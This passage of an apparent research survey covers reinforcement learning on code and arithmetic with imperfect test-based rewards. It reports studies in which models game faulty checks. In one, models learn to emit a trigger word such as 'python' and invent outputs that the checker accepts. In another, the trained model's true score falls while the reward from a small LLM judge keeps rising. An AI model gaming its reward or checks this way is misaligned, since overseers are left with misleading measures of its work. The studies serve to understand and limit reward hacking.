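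### When stricter tests reject correct programs

It is easy to write a test that catches a wrong program if the test can reject correct programs too. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) also failed on the reference fix. The causes included wrong import paths and assertions that stated the opposite of the documented behaviour. Another model judged whether such tests blocked the wrong patch. Of the 61 times it said yes and the answer could be checked by running the code, it was right only 31 times.

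Running every new test on the reference fix removes the worst of these tests, but a test that passes this check can still reject other correct programs. Aggarwal and Hu describe a task to stop a date widget from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue. Two language models judged that 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that are too specific in this way.

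In GRPO, a test that requires exact wording rewards a lucky guess. In one SWE-Gym issue, the task was to add a warning that a feature would be discontinued, and the hidden test required the developers' exact wording. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence earned the reward. Four of the other six failed only because their wording differed.

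Loosening the tests can make them accept wrong programs again. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests on the Verified tasks it had flagged, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches then passed. When they forced it to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed, and many of those were probably wrong.

A test that is fair to one program can be unfair to another. Yao and colleagues tried to save money by reusing each witness test on all the other attempts at the same task. On three benchmarks, this rejected 63.6% of the accepted attempts, but their individual audits had refuted only about half of those rejected. They blame most of the disagreement on vague task descriptions. SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens the tests in advance without using any attempts, rejected 8.5% of the same accepted attempts and agreed with the audits about as often.

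Programming competitions offer a better check because each problem comes with many human solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) needed reliable tests because they wanted to reward fast programs, and a program that skips part of the work can be fast but wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs. The researchers kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on its output.

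When a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, the test, the solution's label or the whole problem could be at fault. Chambon and colleagues filtered tests, solutions and problems, "trading recall for cleaner labels", and kept 2,723 of 12,275 problems. Agreement among human solutions is an imperfect guide, as in the voting methods for parsers. Requiring it discards inputs with several valid outputs and keeps a wrong output if all the solutions share the mistake.

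Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained a model to write better tests. In the first stage, a test earned a reward of 1 if the reference solution produced its expected output. This reward alone encourages trivial tests that every program passes. In the second stage, a given wrong program also had to fail the test. Rewarding only that failure would encourage tests with wrong expected outputs, and requiring both conditions from the start gave a small model almost no reward to learn from.

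The researchers use the tests to choose among N candidate programs by picking the one that passes the most. Let α be the share of tests that the reference solution fails, and δ the share that it passes but a given wrong program fails, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α and the tests are independent, the probability of choosing a wrong program from K tests is at most

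(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

With 16 candidates, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, it takes 127 tests to bring this bound below 5%. A stricter generator with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.5 catches more wrong programs but needs 286 tests, because it also wrongly fails the correct one more often. For a program that fails on only 1 valid input in 100, δ may well be smaller than α unless the generator produces tests for that mistake. When δ is smaller than α, there is no guarantee, however many tests are run.

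On TACO, a set of competition problems, using one self-written test per program to choose among 16 programs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.3 points before this training and by 11.3 points after it. But the wrong programs in the second stage had all failed at least one existing test, so the generator was never trained on one that passed them all. The new tests were also not used to reward programs during training.

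## What training on wrongly accepted programs does to a model

When tests accept wrong programs, the model learns from a reward that contains errors. Most theory about such errors assumes they are random, and random errors mainly slow training. The errors from spurious programs are systematic, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time.

### Random errors

Suppose a check accepts a wrong program with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. A correct program then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

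J = 1 − a − b

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the average reward for correct programs minus the average reward for wrong ones. With a perfect check, J is 1. If the check accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct programs receive 0.9 on average and wrong ones receive 0.2, so J is 0.7. Because GRPO compares programs within a group, its update distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones only by this difference.

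Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of GRPO training. Let u be the total probability that the model gives to wrong programs on a task, σ the standard deviation of the reward, and η the learning rate. The average advantage of a correct program then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, and u changes at the rate

du/dt = −η × (J/σ) × u²(1 − u)²

If J is positive, u falls towards zero and the model learns the task, and the check's errors affect only how fast this happens. If J is 0, nothing changes on average. If J is negative, meaning the check accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones, wrong programs come to dominate.

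Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping rewards while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But training made only two passes through the data, so a model that learned more slowly still ended up worse. Gupta and Joshi list final scores of 20.8 with clean rewards and, at J = 0.3, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

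The formula suggests one reason why false positives do more harm. The table shows the formula's predictions of how fast a model will learn when J is 0.7, compared with a perfect check.

| Errors | Model is right half the time | Model is right 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of correct programs rejected | 73% | 84% |
| 30% of wrong programs accepted | 73% | 15% |

On the hard task, nearly every program is wrong. If 30% of the wrong programs pass anyway, about 30 of them receive the full reward for every correct one, so training mostly reinforces wrong programs.

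Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined whether it matters which test results the errors hit. They trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per exercise, and each earned the share of tests it passed. With a probability of 10%, the researchers turned passes into failures and failures into passes, at one of four levels. They then measured the reward on 90 other exercises with accurate test results:

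| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for all 16 programs at once | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All three results of one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips applied to a whole group of programs did less damage than flips applied to individual programs, but the researchers ran three of the four kinds of flip only once or twice per model.

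Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average push is 1 − 2p times the clean one. This factor is J again, because a and b both equal p. At 30%, seven groups in ten push the model the right way and three push it the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the clean push. Late in training, Qwen3 8B was less than 1 point below the clean runs at every rate up to 20%, and 2.0 points below at 30%. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

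Higher rates led to much lower scores. At 40%, the best score in each run was on average 8.3 points lower than with clean rewards, and at 50%, where J is 0, it was 30.1 points lower. Even at 50%, the model improved on its starting score, probably because a fixed penalty for answers without a code block still applied.

### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time the model returned to an exercise, and they caution that their experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. With new flips, a wrong program rewarded by luck will probably fail the next time, whereas a spurious program will pass again.

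The average J can also be high even though the reward is useless on some exercises. Suppose that on one exercise in ten, every wrong program the model writes is the same spurious one. For that exercise a is 1 and J is 0, so the reward cannot distinguish right programs from wrong ones, however long training lasts. If the tests for the other nine exercises are perfect, the average J is still 0.9.

### The same exercises with two sets of tests

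After auditing test suites, Rajan called for an experiment that would train models on weak tests and on repaired ones with equal computing power. Zhang ran such an experiment in 2026 on 250 MBPP exercises. Zhang rewarded one copy of each model using the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other using the extra tests that the EvalPlus project had generated, about 105 per exercise.

Both copies otherwise trained the same way, with GRPO in groups of eight for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang repeated the whole experiment with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), then tested all the models on 128 other MBPP exercises and 164 HumanEval exercises, using the extra tests each time.

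In this experiment, a false positive is any program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, even if it is correct. Zhang preregistered the main questions, writing down the analysis and criteria before the data existed, and labelled the other analyses exploratory. Exploratory results deserve less trust because someone who has already seen the data can easily choose a comparison that happens to look striking.

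| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness before training and false positives during it | Preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on leaky exercises, in points | Preregistered | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that were truly wrong | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was a false positive | Exploratory | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

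The first row compares each exercise's leakiness before training with the false positives it produced during training. To measure leakiness, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the starting model and calculated the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. For Qwen, this share was 15.3% over all exercises together, but about two thirds of the exercises showed no leaks. The exercises that leaked before training were mostly the same ones that produced false positives during training. The correlation was 0.80, and it hardly changed when Zhang controlled for difficulty.

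The second row shows that the leak was uneven. On the 77 leaky exercises, 45.9% of the programs that earned Qwen a reward were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the false positives. This is probably the most useful result for anyone preparing training data, because measuring it takes only one round of sampling and no training.

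### Higher reward, similar ability

The Qwen copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the extra tests, and nearly all of the difference came from false positives. In the first group, about 50.0% of attempts passed both sets of tests, and another 8.8% passed only the original tests. In the second group, 50.4% of attempts passed the extra tests.

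On the held-out exercises, the copies trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests. Zhang had decided in advance that the original tests would count as no worse if the gap was convincingly below 1.5 points. The upper 95% confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, so this preregistered result met the standard. The overall gap for the other two models also stayed within the 1.5-point limit.

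We would expect a similar result from random errors at the same average rate. The 8.8% of attempts that passed only the original tests make up about 18% of the attempts that failed at least one of the two sets. If the extra tests are taken as correct, a is roughly 0.18 and J is about 0.82. By Rad and colleagues' formula, a model trained with this reward should learn a little more slowly but reach the same final performance.

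But 1.5 points is a generous limit when the gains from training were so small. Training raised Qwen's scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled nearly three quarters of that gain, and a loss of 0.75 points, the largest consistent with the data, would have cancelled more than a third.

The experiment also compares two imperfect rewards, because the extra tests reject some correct programs. If those rejections slowed learning, the experiment would understate the benefit of rejecting wrong programs. The final models were scored with the same tests, so the scores might leave out improvement in correct programs that the tests reject.

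Training on wrongly accepted programs may hurt a model on particular exercises, based on an exploratory comparison. Zhang also measured leakiness on the held-out MBPP exercises. On the 47 leaky ones, the Qwen copies trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than the others, though five exercises accounted for 60% of that gap. On the 81 clean ones, there was practically no difference. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, by 1.39 points, and the Llama result was too noisy to be conclusive.

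### How many of the false positives were wrong

A program may fail an extra test because the test is faulty. Zhang's first two attempts to check for this, on small samples, failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on properties of the tests. In the second, closer inspection did not support Zhang's classification of 6 of 20 programs as wrong. Zhang then audited all 2,821 Qwen false positives under written rules.

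The audit separated wrong programs from those that failed for other reasons. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug that overwrites its running maximum, so the expected output for "Aaa" in the extra tests is 0 when the right answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for that exercise, 48 have the wrong expected output. Another exercise specifies whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals. A third exercise does not specify whether an empty string has balanced brackets, but its tests include that case. Some correct programs failed only because they were too slow for the largest inputs.

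As Zhang found more of these cases and added rules for them, the share of truly wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. New rules could only remove programs from the wrong group, so the revisions weakened the claim that wrong code is rewarded. The final figure is still uncertain, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from a few exercises. One person also judged all the programs.

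About 15% of Qwen's rewarded programs were false positives, so roughly 7% were truly wrong. The other figures are less certain. Zhang examined the Llama programs least thoroughly, and 9.3% of their failures were not valid Python, so the 62.8% in the table does not show that Llama was affected most.

### Selection or learned exploitation

Training could produce these wrong programs by rewarding mistakes that the model already makes, which Zhang calls selection. Or the model could make the mistakes more often because they are rewarded, which would be learned exploitation. The reward did create an incentive for this, because in 11.9% of Qwen's groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were false positives. In such a group, as in the earlier GRPO example, training reinforces only the false positives.

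The incentive was strongest on exercises where every passing program had been a false positive before training. In the groups for these exercises that had both passing and failing programs, 94.6% of the passing programs were false positives. Only 14.9% of these groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% of such groups on clean exercises.

Zhang nevertheless concludes, in an exploratory analysis, that selection explains the results better:

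- **No growth.** In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of Qwen's rewarded programs were false positives, and in the last quarter 15.2%, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.
- **The same outputs before training.** Zhang took 11 exercises with persistent false positives and drew new programs from the three untrained models. On 9 of the 11, the typical rejected output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those of the trained models.
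- **No single favourite program.** On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs had different code.
- **No extra confidence.** DeepSeek and Llama did not become measurably more confident in false positives than in correct programs of similar length.

The comparison with untrained models is the most direct evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Pooling the three models' programs instead of averaging over the models lowers the count from 9 exercises to 7. Five of the 11 exercises, including the three described above, are among Zhang's examples of rejections caused by the extra tests. On those five, many of the "wrong" outputs that the untrained models already produced were acceptable answers. The 55 different programs also do not rule out a learned mistake, because programs with different code can share an error.

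The small number of attempts at each exercise may partly explain the lack of growth. The Qwen model's 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of the programs it wrote in five runs, so it wrote about 32,000 in total. That is about 26 attempts per exercise in each run, or little more than three groups of eight. The exploration loop depends on repeated visits to the same task, so a spurious program had few chances to extend an early lead.

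Zhang therefore preregistered a longer experiment, with new 800-step runs for DeepSeek and Llama and three seeds for each set of tests. The main measure was the share of groups in which all the passing programs were false positives. For both models, this share changed by less than 0.01 points per 100 steps, which again counted as no growth under the preregistered criterion. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that passed both sets of tests kept rising.

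For DeepSeek this is reasonably strong evidence, since the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, a rise would have had to be more than twice as steep to be detected as reliably. By one estimate, false positives also became a slightly larger share of all Llama's attempts, mainly early in training. Correct programs became more common too, so the false positives' share of rewarded programs did not rise. If that estimate is right, training made both more likely, as one would expect when both receive the same reward.

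All runs used the same 250 short exercises and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. Even 800 steps may be too few for some kinds of exploitation to appear. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward and the true score began to diverge only at about step 250 in the logic benchmark where models learned to list labels instead of finding a rule.

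### One habit that pays on every question

The arithmetic experiment with the trigger word "python", which Gupta and Joshi summarise, had a very different outcome. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose this task because a computer can check the answers exactly, so they could add faults to the check and still track the true accuracy.

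Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of new questions that the models answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Fault in the check | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
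| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors lowered the models' scores by between 1.5 and 13.5 points. Faults that depend on what the model writes lowered them far more. With the 10% tolerance, the check was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward for the models to learn from. With the "python" fault, the models became much worse than they were at the start. Egashira and colleagues call the first outcome a plateau and the second a collapse.

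The two trigger words led to different results because different behaviour followed each one. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem normally, whereas a model that learned to write "python" produced code and, without running it, made up the output.

### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

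C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would receive from a perfect check. Suppose a group has two correct answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, each with −1. If the trigger occurs in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. If the trigger occurs only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −1.

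They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a check that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The starting model used each of these phrases in 5% to 15% of its answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
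| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare. A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model kept repeating the instructions and never gave an answer. A rare phrase associated with wrong answers did little harm, presumably because the model learned to answer correctly before the phrase became common.

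With the single words too, the fault's effect depended on how often the model wrote them. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. The effect also depended on how reliably the check accepted "python" answers. When it accepted them only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the fault at all.

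A check's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well the model will turn out. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the check made fewer errors at first than when they accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The main pattern held across three seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to very small models.

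Using a perfect check to assign rewards on one training step in ten rescued most of the runs that would have plateaued, but only delayed the collapse with "python". Preventing that collapse took a perfect check on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This suggests that running extended tests on some training steps could be worthwhile for programming exercises, despite the extra computation, though these experiments did not try it.

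### Why one model collapsed and the other did not

Gupta and Joshi attribute the different results of such studies to whether the model can exploit the error. This explains why random errors do comparatively little harm, since nothing a model writes can make them more likely. But it doesn't explain Zhang's results, because those models could exploit the leaky tests and regularly did. The harm probably depends mainly on whether a single behaviour earns undeserved reward on many tasks.

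In the arithmetic experiment, the word "python" worked on every question, whatever the numbers. The models made 128,000 attempts, and each rewarded use of the word made them more likely to use it again. In Zhang's experiment, a mistake about capital letters earned no reward on an exercise about brackets. Each mistake had only about 26 attempts in which to become more common, while training on the other exercises mostly rewarded correct programs.

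Guu and colleagues' parser learned to identify people only by their position, an older example of a habit that was rewarded on many tasks. A model could similarly learn to start every running maximum at 0 if many exercises lack tests with negative numbers. That habit also appears in many correct programs, so its conditional advantage may well be positive, which would make a plateau more likely than a collapse. Zhang's audit ranks exercises by leakiness, so it would not reveal a weak habit spread thinly across many of them.

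This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks, training length and how often the check was wrong. A direct test would keep these fixed and change only the number of exercises that reward the same mistake.

Plesner and colleagues give a more natural example from two further runs on the same MBPP exercises. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, and the prediction served as the reward. Such a judge is likely to make the same kind of error on many exercises. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the true score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 that real tests produced. They did only one run per judge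 and did not establish what the model trained with the smaller judge had learned to exploit.
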